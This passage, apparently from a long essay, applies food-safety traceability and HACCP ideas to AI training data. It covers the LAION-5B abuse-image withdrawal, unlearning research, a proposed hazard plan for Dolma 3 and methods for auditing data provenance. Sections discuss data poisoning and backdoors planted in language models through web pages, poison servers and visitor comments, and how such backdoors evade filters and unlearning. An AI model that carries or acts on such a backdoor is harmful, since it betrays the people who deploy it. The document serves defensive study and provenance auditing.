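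Someone could have acted on the problem earlier. 404 Media reports that a user flagged a suspicious entry to the hosting site Hugging Face in August 2022, and that one of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later. LAION complains that it learned of the Stanford findings from a journalist the day before publication, although the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or months. The food rule requires each company to name a contact person for its tracing records, and dataset maintainers could do the same at almost no cost.

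### A clean list that could expose the bad links

LAION (2023) announced on December 19 that it was taking down its datasets. It also urged anyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspected material.

Simply deleting the bad links and republishing the list would have been dangerous, because anyone with the old list could compare the two and see which links were missing. Thiel told Hendrix that he had first hoped to clean the datasets, but this problem convinced him that they needed much more drastic changes.

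In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada had given it 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and web addresses, and Thiel had provided more. LAION compared these with the image hashes it had computed to guard against data poisoning, and found 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. It removed those links and about 65 million others that its filters had flagged as suspicious, so about one removed link in 29,000 was a known match.

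Like the spinach processor, LAION withdrew far more than it knew to be bad, though it did so partly to hide the bad items among the rest. It removed about 1.1% of the dataset, a far smaller share than a strict hash check would have rejected in Conceptual Captions 3M.

LAION presents 2,236 links as an upper limit that refutes higher estimates, but the limit applies only to material that was on the lists and still had the same hash. The count would miss an abuse image that nobody had reported, or a known image that a website had resized. It may also be too high as a count of working links, since LAION thinks about 1,228 were already dead. Even with these caveats, the figure doesn't show how many illegal images the original dataset led to when people first downloaded it.

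### What stayed in circulation

| Item | What happened |
|---|---|
| LAION's own lists of links | LAION withdrew them in December 2023 and released a cleaned LAION-5B in August 2024 |
| Other people's copies of the lists | LAION asked the holders to delete or clean them |
| Images already downloaded | Each holder had to find and delete them |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but another copy remained available |
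| Models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No general recall |

LAION could trace one step back because every entry included a web address. But it had no complete record of who had received the list, and each recipient could make further copies. Holders of old copies can clean them by comparing them with Re-LAION-5B, but LAION can't check whether they have. People must state their affiliation before they download the new version, so LAION should at least know whom to contact next time.

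Thiel considered the models a bigger problem than the lists. In December 2023, he told Hendrix that he knew of no models that had been withdrawn, and that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway removed its copy eight months later, days after a researcher asked why it was still available. The company told ABC News that the removal was a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained (*Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*).

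Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes a copy of the model uploaded by someone unconnected with Runway. The card lists the parts of LAION-5B that the developers used, but not which images they managed to download, so readers can't tell from the card which of the illegal images, if any, the model was trained on.

NudeNet, a smaller dataset, shows how hard it is to trace data forward through published research. It had been available since 2019 and held more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors. According to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, nearly 680 of them were images that the centre knew or suspected were abusive or harmful material involving minors. The centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed,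 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. A notice sent only to people who had downloaded the images would have missed many of the projects that depended on them.

### Why a model can't return one lot

Training on each lot adjusts many of the same numbers inside the model, so a developer can't simply remove one lot from a trained model. Subtracting the adjustments made during training on that lot wouldn't undo its influence, because the lot also changed what the model learned from later data.

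Deleting the lot and retraining the model from a point before the lot's first use removes that influence. The model card for the first version of Stable Diffusion lists 150,000 GPU-hours of training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, repeating that training would cost $300,000, and training a large language model can cost hundreds of times as much. Starting from a saved checkpoint could shorten the work, but pipelines usually shuffle their data, so the first bad item probably appears near the beginning of training.

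Retraining a model with only the illegal images removed might not eliminate the harmful ability either. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, says that the illegal images probably influenced the models, but that models can also combine what they learn from lawful adult images and ordinary pictures of children. Thiel recommended more substantial changes to the datasets, such as excluding explicit material or images of children.

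### Twenty shards and removable modules

Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed setting up training in advance so that any later retraining takes less computing time. Their method, SISA, divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. If there are 20 equal shards and a bad lot is confined to one, only that shard's model has to be retrained. For a job the size of Stable Diffusion's, that would take 7,500 hours instead of 150,000.

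Random sharding loses most of this saving. If ten bad documents land in shards at random, the expected number of affected shards is:

20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8

LAION's 2,236 matched links would almost certainly have appeared in all 20 shards. To isolate a fault, the developer has to keep each lot together and guess beforehand what kind of fault will occur. Sharding by crawl month would isolate a crawler fault but scatter the pages of a hijacked website across shards.

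Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study fitted a formula for the prediction error of language models, in which the part due to limited data is 410.7 / D^0.28, where D is the number of training tokens. Cutting the data from one trillion tokens to 50 billion raises this part from 0.18 to 0.41, which means about 27% higher perplexity. Epoch AI's later refit of the same data implies about 18%. Combining the models would undo some of this increase, but if each is as large as the original, running all 20 takes 20 times as much computation per answer.

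Bourtoule and colleagues tested their method on image and purchase-record classifiers, not on large language models. It made retraining 4.6 times faster on the purchase records, but only about 1.4 times faster on ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task. Starting from an already trained model kept the loss of accuracy small, but that model has its own training data, which the method doesn't split into shards.

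Sharding could also weaken a backdoor. If 20 language models average their predictions equally and only one is poisoned, that model can add at most five percentage points to the probability of the word the attacker wants. This protection fails if the attacker's pages reach most of the shards.

FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, uses removable modules instead. Each data owner starts from the same public model and trains an additional module on their own data. The combined model sends text through the most suitable modules, and the developer can remove a module without retraining the others. Across 31 tasks, the combined model's average score was 41% higher than the public model's.

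This would suit licensed archives, where each supplier's data can have its own module. It would help much less with the open web, because the shared public model learned from pooled web text and stays in place whichever module the developer removes. The modules also have to stay separate, because if the developer later trains the whole model on all the data together, removing a supplier's module no longer removes everything the model learned from that supplier's data.

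### Unlearning after training

Unlearning methods try to make a finished model forget something with a relatively small amount of extra training. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models trained on poisoned data. None reliably removed the effects of the poison, even though the researchers specified which examples to forget, which a real developer often could not do.

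A model can also appear to have lost information that it still contains. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities. Compressing the models by storing each internal number in four bits, a common way to make them cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. A test of the uncompressed model would therefore have been poor evidence that a recall had worked.

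More thorough removal takes nearly as much computing as retraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) partly scrambled the internal numbers of a copy of an unlearned model, then trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model. The result resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. But the two models share an origin, and unwanted traits pass most easily through unrelated data between models that do. A developer using this method to remove an unknown backdoor would also have to test for such transfer.

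Filtering before training worked better in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models treated after training with existing methods. But the researchers knew which subject to remove, unlike a developer looking for an unknown trigger.

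### From an output back to the training text

In the spinach outbreak, investigators started with a patient and worked backwards. OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool from Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, lets people work backwards in a similar way from an open model's answer. It finds long passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It can search trillions of tokens within seconds.

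The tool could be very useful if a backdoored agent tried to run a program from a strange web address. The address might appear in the poisoned documents, whose records could then show which website and crawl they came from. The tool would help little with a preference learned from many differently worded pages, and not at all with a trait learned from lists of numbers.

A match also doesn't prove that a document caused the answer. A common phrase may occur in thousands of pages, and the model might have produced it without any one of them. The spinach investigators had the same difficulty until they matched the bacterial strain, because the code alone pointed to four fields. The corresponding check for a model would be to retrain it without the suspect documents and see whether the behaviour disappears. A small model might be enough for a first test, but a negative result wouldn't rule out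 the documents, since some backdoors work much better in larger models.

### What could count as a lot of web data

Web pages don't come already divided into lots, so a developer has to decide what counts as one. The options below are proposals based on the food rule and the measured data cases.

| Lot definition | What a developer could withdraw | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One crawl | Everything from a month when the crawler malfunctioned | Could discard billions of good pages to remove a few bad ones |
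| One domain | All pages from a hijacked site or a known maze | A large platform combines millions of unrelated authors |
| One domain within a date range | Pages saved after a site changed hands | The date of the change may be uncertain |
| One pipeline version | Everything that a faulty filter or rewriting model processed | Doesn't identify a bad source |

No single definition covers all these faults, but one code can contain several fields, as P227A did. A code for web text could combine the domain, the capture date and the pipeline version. If a domain changed owners in May, the developer could withdraw the pages saved since May and keep the older ones. If a text extractor had a fault, the developer could find every page it had processed.

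FineWeb already keeps enough of this information that researchers matched one of its documents to a single capture of a maze page. Social networks and forums would need a finer code, preferably with a separate identifier for each page or post. Recording the author could narrow a withdrawal further but would create a privacy problem, so a developer might store those records separately and restrict who can read them.

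Deduplication can hide where a text came from. Suppose a poisoned article appears on both a hijacked site and a legitimate one that copied it, and the pipeline keeps only the legitimate site's copy. Withdrawing the hijacked domain would then leave the article in the dataset. The record for the remaining copy should therefore list every source the pipeline merged into it, just as a salad company must link its new lot code to the codes of its ingredients.

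The developer also needs a record of which models trained on each lot, and of any later models built from them or trained on their outputs. The developer could test all this with a practice recall, in which someone chooses a domain at random and gives the staff 24 hours, the food rule's usual deadline, to list every dataset and model that its pages reached. In a real recall, the developer could then at least stop using those datasets the same day, and would know which models to test, restrict or retrain.

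## A hazard plan drafted for an open pipeline, Dolma 3

Most companies keep their training pipelines private, so an outsider can't say where a limit or a lot code would go. The Allen Institute for AI, however, published the data, code and settings behind its Olmo 3 models, including Dolma 3. The hazard plan below for Dolma 3 is an illustration. The institute hasn't adopted it, no standards body has reviewed it, and nobody has tested most of its limits.

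A HACCP team starts by describing the product and its users. Under the Codex Alimentarius, the team should also consider known misuse, such as people stirring a soup mix into a dip without cooking it. Anyone can download Olmo 3 and turn it into an agent that runs commands, so the team can't assume the model will only answer questions.

### How the institute makes Dolma 3

According to *Olmo 3*, the web text comes from 104 Common Crawl collections made between 2013 and 2024. The team extracted the text of some collections itself and, for the rest, used text that another project, DCLM, had already extracted.

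Simple rules then remove most of the pages. Length limits remove 103 billion, symbol limits remove 57 billion, and a test for repetition within a page removes 32 billion. After a test for English and some checks on sentences, 38.7 billion pages remain, and removing duplicates leaves 9.7 billion. Classifiers sort these into 24 topics, with 20 quality bands per topic. The team drops the lowest-quality 40% of each topic and repeats the best pages.

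The final pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76% of them, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. The rest come from mathematical pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia. A shorter stage called midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills. The team labels about 58% of that data synthetic, and other companies' models generated much of it. Post-training data comes last, including about 2.3 million worked examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

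The published removals for each rule total 216.9 billion documents, but the pool shrank by only 213.9 billion. The listed percentages imply a starting pool of about 256 billion documents instead of the stated 252.6 billion, so the team probably used two slightly different starting counts. The discrepancy is harmless here, but food auditors look for such gaps because material that went in and didn't come out as product or waste may have gone somewhere it shouldn't.

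### The trial plan

Controls marked "existing" are already in the pipeline. The others are proposals based on the measured cases, as are most of the limits.

| Step | Hazard | Control | Possible limit | Monitoring | Response | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive crawl data | Files altered after Common Crawl or DCLM released them | Compare hashes (proposed) | Every file matches | Program checks each file on arrival | Set the file aside and fetch it again | Supplier, crawl, date, hash |
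| Filter addresses | Pages from known mazes and poison servers | Blocklist (existing for spam and adult sites) | No page from a listed address | Program checks every address | Delete the pages and search older crawls | List version, matches |
| Extract text | Comments planted by visitors | Drop comment sections (proposed) | At most 1% of inserted test comments survive | Staff run test pages through each new version | Repair the extractor and repeat the extraction | Version, settings, test results |
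| Repeat high-scoring pages | Planted text copied up to seven times | Don't repeat pages with open comment forms (proposed) | One copy of any such page | Program checks the list of repeats | Remove the extra copies | Score, form status, copies used |
| Admit midtraining data | Markers from chat transcripts | Strip the markers (existing) | No markers | Program searches every document | Strip them again and check the source | Count by source |
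| Admit midtraining and post-training data | Copies of test questions | Overlap matching (existing) | No match above a set score | Program scans every item | Delete the item and check the rest of its dataset | Benchmark list, matches |
| Admit post-training data | Text from an unidentified model or one that failed safety tests | Check who wrote it (partly existing) | No such items | Staff check each delivery's records | Reject it or generate new answers | Model, version, instructions |
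| Load data for training | Files altered by an insider | Compare with hashes stored elsewhere (proposed) | Every file matches | Program checks just before training | Stop and restore the original | Hashes, access log |

Removing chat markers, the special codes that separate the turns of a conversation, is the best match for pasteurisation. The hazard is known exactly, the control leaves the conversation usable, and an experiment supports the limit of zero markers. When the team included the markers in a trial midtraining run, the model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 49.4 to zero, mostly because the model kept producing the codes and the scoring program couldn't read its answers. Replacing the codes with ordinary words gave a score of 46.0. The limit is cautious because the team compared data full of markers with data that had none, so a few markers might be harmless.

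The 1% limit for comments has no such support, because nobody has found a harmless dose of poison.

### Three steps through the decision tree

The first step to assess is the receipt of crawl files, where the hazard is altered files. General precautions such as secure connections can't reveal a file that someone changed on the supplier's server, so the answer to question 1 is no. A hash comparison is a specific control, so the answer to question 2 is yes. No later step compares the file with the original, so the answer to question 3 is no. The comparison can catch any altered file, so the answer to question 4 is yes and receipt is a critical control point (CCP).

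This depends on the supplier publishing hashes somewhere an attacker couldn't also change them. If the supplier doesn't, the answer to question 4 is no, and under Codex the producer should change the process. For text that DCLM extracted, the institute could run the same version of the extractor on a sample of pages from the original crawl and compare the output with DCLM's text.

For planted comments, the decision tree this time sends the team past receipt to later steps. The comments were already on the page when Common Crawl saved it, so the hash matches, and receipt has no specific control for them. Extraction could become the CCP if tests show that the extractor reliably removes comments.

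The quality filter fails at question 2 because it favours pages resembling a set of popular explanations and chatbot conversations, which isn't a specific control for planted text. Its cutoff is a problem even for controlling ordinary rubbish, since a critical limit has to separate acceptable from unacceptable material. The team drops the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic whatever the scores are, so the filter discards 40% of a topic full of excellent pages and keeps 60% of a topic full of rubbish.

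The filter is general hygiene. The rule about which pages to repeat is what Codex calls a hygiene measure that needs greater attention, a category between routine hygiene and CCPs. An example from food safety is cleaning a mincer more strictly when people will eat the meat lightly cooked. Limiting repeats would reduce the amount of planted text without eliminating it.

Admission of post-training data is a CCP for only some hazards. It is one for copied test questions, because overlap matching specifically controls that hazard and no later step does. The Olmo team deletes an item if it contains at least half of a test question's eight-token runs. The large leak of ZebraLogic puzzles into the reinforcement-learning data shows why someone should also verify that the check ran on every dataset. Most reworded questions pass the check, so the answer to question 4 is no for them.

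Checking the records can qualify for text from unidentified models. The institute already names each source dataset and the models that wrote most of the answers, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. It also describes a corrective action: after training the smaller reasoning model, the team removed answers in which a model called itself something other than Olmo, along with irrelevant requests, such as those for photos. As a result, the larger model's training set had 14,552 fewer examples. The published table gives the size of both training sets, so a reader can tell which model trained on which version.

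### Hazards with no control point

Several important hazards have no CCP in the pipeline. A website owner can put a false claim in the main text of an article, where removing comments won't help. A backdoor with an unknown trigger can get through every check in the table. An identified model that passed its safety tests may still have a trait that nobody tested for.

Codex requires a change to the product or process in such cases. The institute could leave out the most exposed sources, or move the control to a later step, such as a check before an agent runs a command. But people who download Olmo 3 run it on their own computers, so the institute can't make them use the check. It could supply the check with its agent software, turn it on by default and explain the hazard in the documentation, much as a poultry company prints cooking instructions. Codex counts everything up to final consumption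 as part of the food chain, so a hazard analysis can include steps that the customer carries out.

The gap in screening for personal information is easier to fix. For PDFs, the team used language models to find documents such as bank statements and removed 4.9% of the collection. This check covered only the first page of each document, so it would miss an address on page two. *Olmo 3* describes no similar step for web pages, which supply most of the text.

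### Other methods on the same pipeline

In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues adapt Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, the technique that inspired HACCP, to machine learning. Most of them work at the self-driving vehicle company Torc. They divide development into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model, and ask how each step could fail. A team rates each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings to decide what to fix first.

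A team rating Dolma 3's hazards on scales from 1 to 10 might give planted comments 7 for severity, 4 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to a score of 252. An extractor that drops every table might get 4, 4 and 2, for a score of 32. These ratings are invented, and a real team would also largely have to guess at frequency, because an attacker can do something that has never happened before. Multiplying the ratings can also hide a disastrous failure, because one rated 10 for severity, 1 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection scores 40, the same as one rated 4, 5 and 2.

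The method is better than HACCP at finding failures nobody has thought of, because it starts with a step in the pipeline instead of a list of possible hazards in the data. The first version of the institute's overlap-matching program missed copies of SQuAD, a reading test, because of a preprocessing fault. A HACCP table would have listed leaked questions as a controlled hazard, and only later verification would have exposed the fault. A team asking how the matching step could fail might have anticipated it.

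Its mitigations are less specific. Schmitt and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring to catch bad data, with alerts for "significant deviations", but leave each team to decide what is significant. HACCP would require a numerical threshold, evidence to support it, and a written procedure for responding to alerts.

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) classifies the people and organisations behind an AI system rather than its failures. For data, it distinguishes creators, hosts who store it, aggregators who define a collection, and users who train on it. These roles help trace the scientific papers in Dolma 3. Researchers wrote the papers, and the preprint server arXiv hosted them. The RedPajama project collected them, another project, Proof-Pile-2, reused that collection, and the institute took its copy from Proof-Pile-2.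 The plan's single row for receiving crawl data would miss two organisations that could have changed the papers.

A role map shows whom to ask about a suspicious file and who could have altered it, but not whether the file is acceptable. Sheh and Geappen present their classification as a first step towards more formal risk management, so this is more a limit of its purpose than a defect.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI data security. It recommends provenance records, hash checks, digital signatures, encryption and access controls, and discusses hijacked links and Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot. A digital signature would improve the first row of the plan because it shows who issued a file as well as whether the file has changed. The guidance deals with attackers more directly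 than HACCP, but it sets no measurable limit for planted text in an ordinary crawl.

Developers who use these methods still need several defences. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) examined the AI supply chain for Germany's federal information-security office. They concluded that an adaptive attacker may get around any single published AI-specific defence, so developers need to combine measures at different levels.

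HACCP is most useful at the few steps where a developer can set a limit and has evidence for it. The institute could use the Torc method to look for failures, the role map to find everyone with access, and the agencies' guidance to protect the files. Putting all of that in a HACCP table would produce many rows with vague limits, which staff would soon ignore.

### What strict control would cost

The institute could tolerate many false rejections. A check that wrongly rejected 1% of the 9.7 billion cleaned web documents would discard 97 million, but the final mix uses no more than about a third of the documents, so the institute could replace the losses from the rest. A more serious concern is that the check may reject certain kinds of page more than others.

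Strict source control would remove much more data. A rule that accepted text only from authors under contract would exclude the whole pretraining mix, since strangers wrote the web pages, PDFs, code, papers and encyclopedia articles. A milder rule that excluded only the web pages would leave about 1.13 trillion tokens, which the institute would have to repeat just over five times to fill the same training run. This might be possible, since the team tries not to repeat any kind of data more than about four to seven times, but 86% of the remaining text would come from academic PDFs.

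An experiment in *Olmo 3* suggests that developers can use fewer documents without serious harm to the model. The team trained 1-billion-parameter models on either the best half of the web text, repeated 1.1 times, or the best 5%, repeated 11.1 times. The smaller selection increased prediction error on general questions by about 2% and slightly reduced it on mathematics and code. But the team chose those pages for quality, and a selection based on trusted suppliers could do worse. Repetition might also harm larger models more.

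The institute already uses something like an approved-supplier list for a small part of its data. For midtraining, its crawler started from hand-picked lists of scientific and educational websites, and the team still kept only the top 2.8% of what it collected. Small sites are unlikely to appear on such lists because reviewing them takes too much time for the number of pages they provide. Ten minutes of review may cover a million pages from a large publisher but only 50 from a hobbyist's site.

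Dolma 3's pipeline removes almost all pages in other languages. In the raw crawl sample mentioned earlier, about 72% of pages weren't in English. If that share holds for Dolma 3's crawls, they contained about 180 billion non-English pages. The English test removed only 6.2 billion, so earlier rules must have removed most of the others. Someone who adapts the pipeline to another language by changing only the language test could therefore lose many good pages to rules designed for English. A hazard plan should record how many pages each rule removes in each language, because a rule's total doesn't show this.

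### Who would validate the limits

Codex Alimentarius lets a food company rely on published research, official guidance or a manufacturer's study instead of running every experiment itself. A manufacturer's study might, for example, establish the time, temperature and layer depth for dry-roasting nuts. Training data has no comparable authority, and a developer that sets its own limit has an incentive to choose one its data already meets.

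Repeating HALFLIFE's test with planted comments should cost very little, since the institute spent only about $11,300 running the rule-based filters on all 252.6 billion documents. Finding a safe dose of poison would cost far more. Training the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model would cost about $2.75 million at the team's assumed rental price, so three runs with poison and three without would cost $16.5 million.

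The institute could get some evidence from trials it already runs. To judge a possible midtraining dataset, the team usually mixes 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, continues training a model on the mixture, and compares the result with a model trained on web text alone. It ran more than 80 such trials for mathematics. The trials measure benchmark scores, but the team could also test the same models for unwanted behaviour with little extra work. Suspicious datasets would need several trials, with different proportions of web text.

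The people who maintain extraction software may be the best ones to test it, because many developers use the same few extractors, just as many factories buy the same roasting machine. The maintainers could test how well each new version removes comments and publish the results. Each developer would then need only a smaller test on its own crawl, repeated whenever it changed the extractor or its settings.

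## What an audit of data provenance can verify

An outside auditor could use a developer's records to test four claims: that the data files are unchanged, that they came from the stated sources, that the developer trained the model only on them, and that they contain nothing harmful. "Verified data" could mean any of these. An auditor can check in seconds whether a file has changed, but no known method can show that a large dataset is harmless. A dishonest or mistaken developer may therefore pass an audit that tested an easier claim than the one the buyer had in mind.

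### Signed records for every step

To check that files are unchanged, an auditor recomputes their hashes and compares them with a list of the original hashes. Someone who can alter the files may also be able to alter the list, so the list needs a digital signature. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the list and that it hasn't changed since. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool called model signing, which hashes every file of a trained model and signs the list, and the same method works for a dataset.

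The open framework in-toto, made for recording how software is built, can also record the steps that produced a dataset, which a signature on the finished dataset doesn't show. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files. If someone added a file to Dolma 3 between text extraction and filtering, the filtering record would list an input that extraction never produced, and the auditor's check would fail.

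A related standard, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), grades how far to trust such records. At level 1, a record only has to exist, so a developer could type it by hand. At level 2, the service that builds the software signs the record. At level 3, that service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the jobs it runs.

These records show which files entered and left a step, but not what happened inside it. An employee who added 300 documents during filtering would still produce a valid record, with correct hashes and a genuine signature. The auditor could catch this by running the filter again, because a rule-based filter always gives the same output for the same input. Such filters take little compute, so an auditor could repeat that step on a whole crawl instead of a sample.

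Repeating the training itself is harder. Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) that two training runs with the same code and data don't produce identical files. A matching hash therefore shows that a checkpoint is the one somebody signed, but not that the described procedure produced it. They also argue that in-toto and SLSA can't properly represent a model's ancestry, which may include several earlier models and datasets from different organisations.

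A malicious file can also carry a genuine signature. In early 2026, attackers compromised the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a program that connects software to language models, and published a version with a backdoor. Attackers who control a pipeline that signs whatever it releases get valid signatures for their own files.

Even software companies find these records difficult to use. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar et al., 2026) reports on a meeting of ten practitioners from eight organisations. Many were unsure how to apply the SLSA levels, and they described trouble with the volume of records, replacing signing keys and the long life of stored files. They discussed signed records for training data and individual training steps only as ideas for the future. The organisations all worked actively on software security, so others are probably further behind.

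### Where the data came from

A crawl record gives a page's address and the time of capture, but the crawler's operator writes it. Most websites use encrypted connections, which let the crawler confirm that it has reached the right server. These connections don't prove to anyone else what the server sent, because the crawler and the server share the keys, so the operator could make up a convincing transcript afterwards.

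An auditor therefore needs an independent copy. Common Crawl's public archive provides one for pages that came from Common Crawl. For a private crawl, the auditor could compare a sample of pages with copies in a public archive from around the same date, although many differences would be ordinary edits. Even an accurate record traces a page only to the server that sent it, so it wouldn't identify text that a website had relayed from Poison Fountain.

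For datasets that someone else compiled, the auditor depends on documentation. *Datasheets for Datasets* is a widely used template in which compilers describe how they collected and processed the data, what it contains and who maintains it. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing the components of software, now have fields for training datasets, their origin and licences. Sheh and Geappen compare these lists to the ingredients on a food packet, and model cards, which describe a model's performance and intended uses, to the nutrition label.

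People often leave provenance fields blank or fill them in wrongly. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning language models. With help from legal experts, they traced each dataset to its creators' pages and papers, and compared the licence given there with those listed on three websites where developers look for data.

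| Website | Licence missing | Licence too permissive or missing a restriction | Restricted datasets labelled as open to commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 58 of 432 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 122 of 432 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 7 of 432 |

The third column shows the percentages Mahari and colleagues give for licences that are "too permissive", but their counts show that in most of these cases no licence was listed. If a dataset was for academic use only and the website listed no licence, they counted the website as too permissive. The last column, calculated from the same counts, includes only datasets whose listed licence was wrong. On Hugging Face, that was still more than a quarter of the restricted datasets. Uploaders often applied the licence for a project's code to its data. The number of restricted datasets is debatable because the researchers counted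 OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, and those terms may not bind people who obtained the data from someone else.

Tracing reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30%, so much of the missing information existed. But recovering it took a large team, whose volunteers read roughly 500 papers to find out where the text came from. For 7% of the datasets, the most specific source they found was an undisclosed collection of web pages. A licence is one of the easiest facts to record, so an auditor should expect larger gaps in the records that matter more for safety, such as which model wrote an answer and what instructions it was given.

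### Whether the model trained on that data

A developer could keep perfect records of one dataset and train the model on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers give a verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier runs lightweight tests on every part of the transcript and repeats the training only for parts that look suspicious.

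The main test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers recent training text better than older text. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the test measures:

M(d, W) = average loss on documents kept out of training − loss on d

Loss is the model's prediction error, so M is high if the model predicts d unusually well. In an honest transcript, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped the data, the jump is missing or too small. The developer must also derive the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one document would change the entire order. This makes it very hard to construct a false dataset that fits the real checkpoints.

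Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They caught transcripts that joined two separate training runs, and others containing fake checkpoints they had made by blending real ones. They could also detect when training had skipped as little as 5% of the data in part of the run.

Undeclared additions are harder to catch, because the verifier can't test the model's memory of documents nobody has disclosed. In one experiment, retraining the affected part of the run did reveal an addition of 5% (about 25 million of that part's roughly 490 million tokens), but the verifier has to know which part to retrain. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in other experiments held about 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of one part. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions or planted backdoors. It also doesn't work for reinforcement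 learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address small additions by recording every update to the model. A program running alongside the training signs a fingerprint of each batch of data and of the model before and after the update. It then replays a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data really produces the recorded change. If k updates are false and the program chooses independently which ones to replay, the chance of catching at least one is:

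1 − 0.99^k

An auditor who replays a random 1% of training updates has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 false updates and a chance of over 99% if there are 500, but only a 1% chance if there is just one. In experiments that spread undeclared data evenly over the training run, detection was nearly certain at amounts known to poison a model. To catch additions confined to a few updates, an auditor would have to replay a larger share of the run, which takes more compute.

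The signing program runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge, copy or modify it, and they disguise its code to make this difficult. They also describe a stricter version based on cryptographic proofs, but their speed measurements are for the disguised version. An intact record is of little use if the developer can make the program sign false statements. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its simpler training ledger. The ledger's checks can show that nobody has changed the entries since the developer made them, but not that the training happened as recorded.

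Secure hardware is another way to protect the recording program. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its contents and signs a statement of which software it loaded. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on four chips took 8.7 times as long on average in trusted execution environments, mostly because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a slowdown of only 10% to 13% on eight newer chips. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they did not test security.

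Companies mostly buy the hardware to keep their data secret from the cloud provider that owns the machine. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers have kept it fast partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. This is a problem for auditing because the developer under suspicion may own the building and the machine, and so have the access needed to tamper with it. An auditor would have more reason to trust the signed statement if the developer rented the machines from a company with no stake in the result.

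A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of data that proves someone carried out a specified computation correctly, without revealing its private inputs. It doesn't require trust in any chip. If the computation includes the dataset's hash, the proof can tie the model to that dataset. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop could check the proof for a complete fine-tuning run in about a fifth of a second.

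Producing the proofs is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one training step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would need two to four weeks of proving on one chip. These figures are for LoRA, which trains only small add-ons to a model, and proving a full pretraining run would take far longer.

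| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tests on 1% of the data | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the training computation, not counting any retraining |
| Signed updates, with 1% replayed | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Secure hardware on eight chips | About 43 billion | 10% to 13% slower |
| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 1,000 times as long as the training step |

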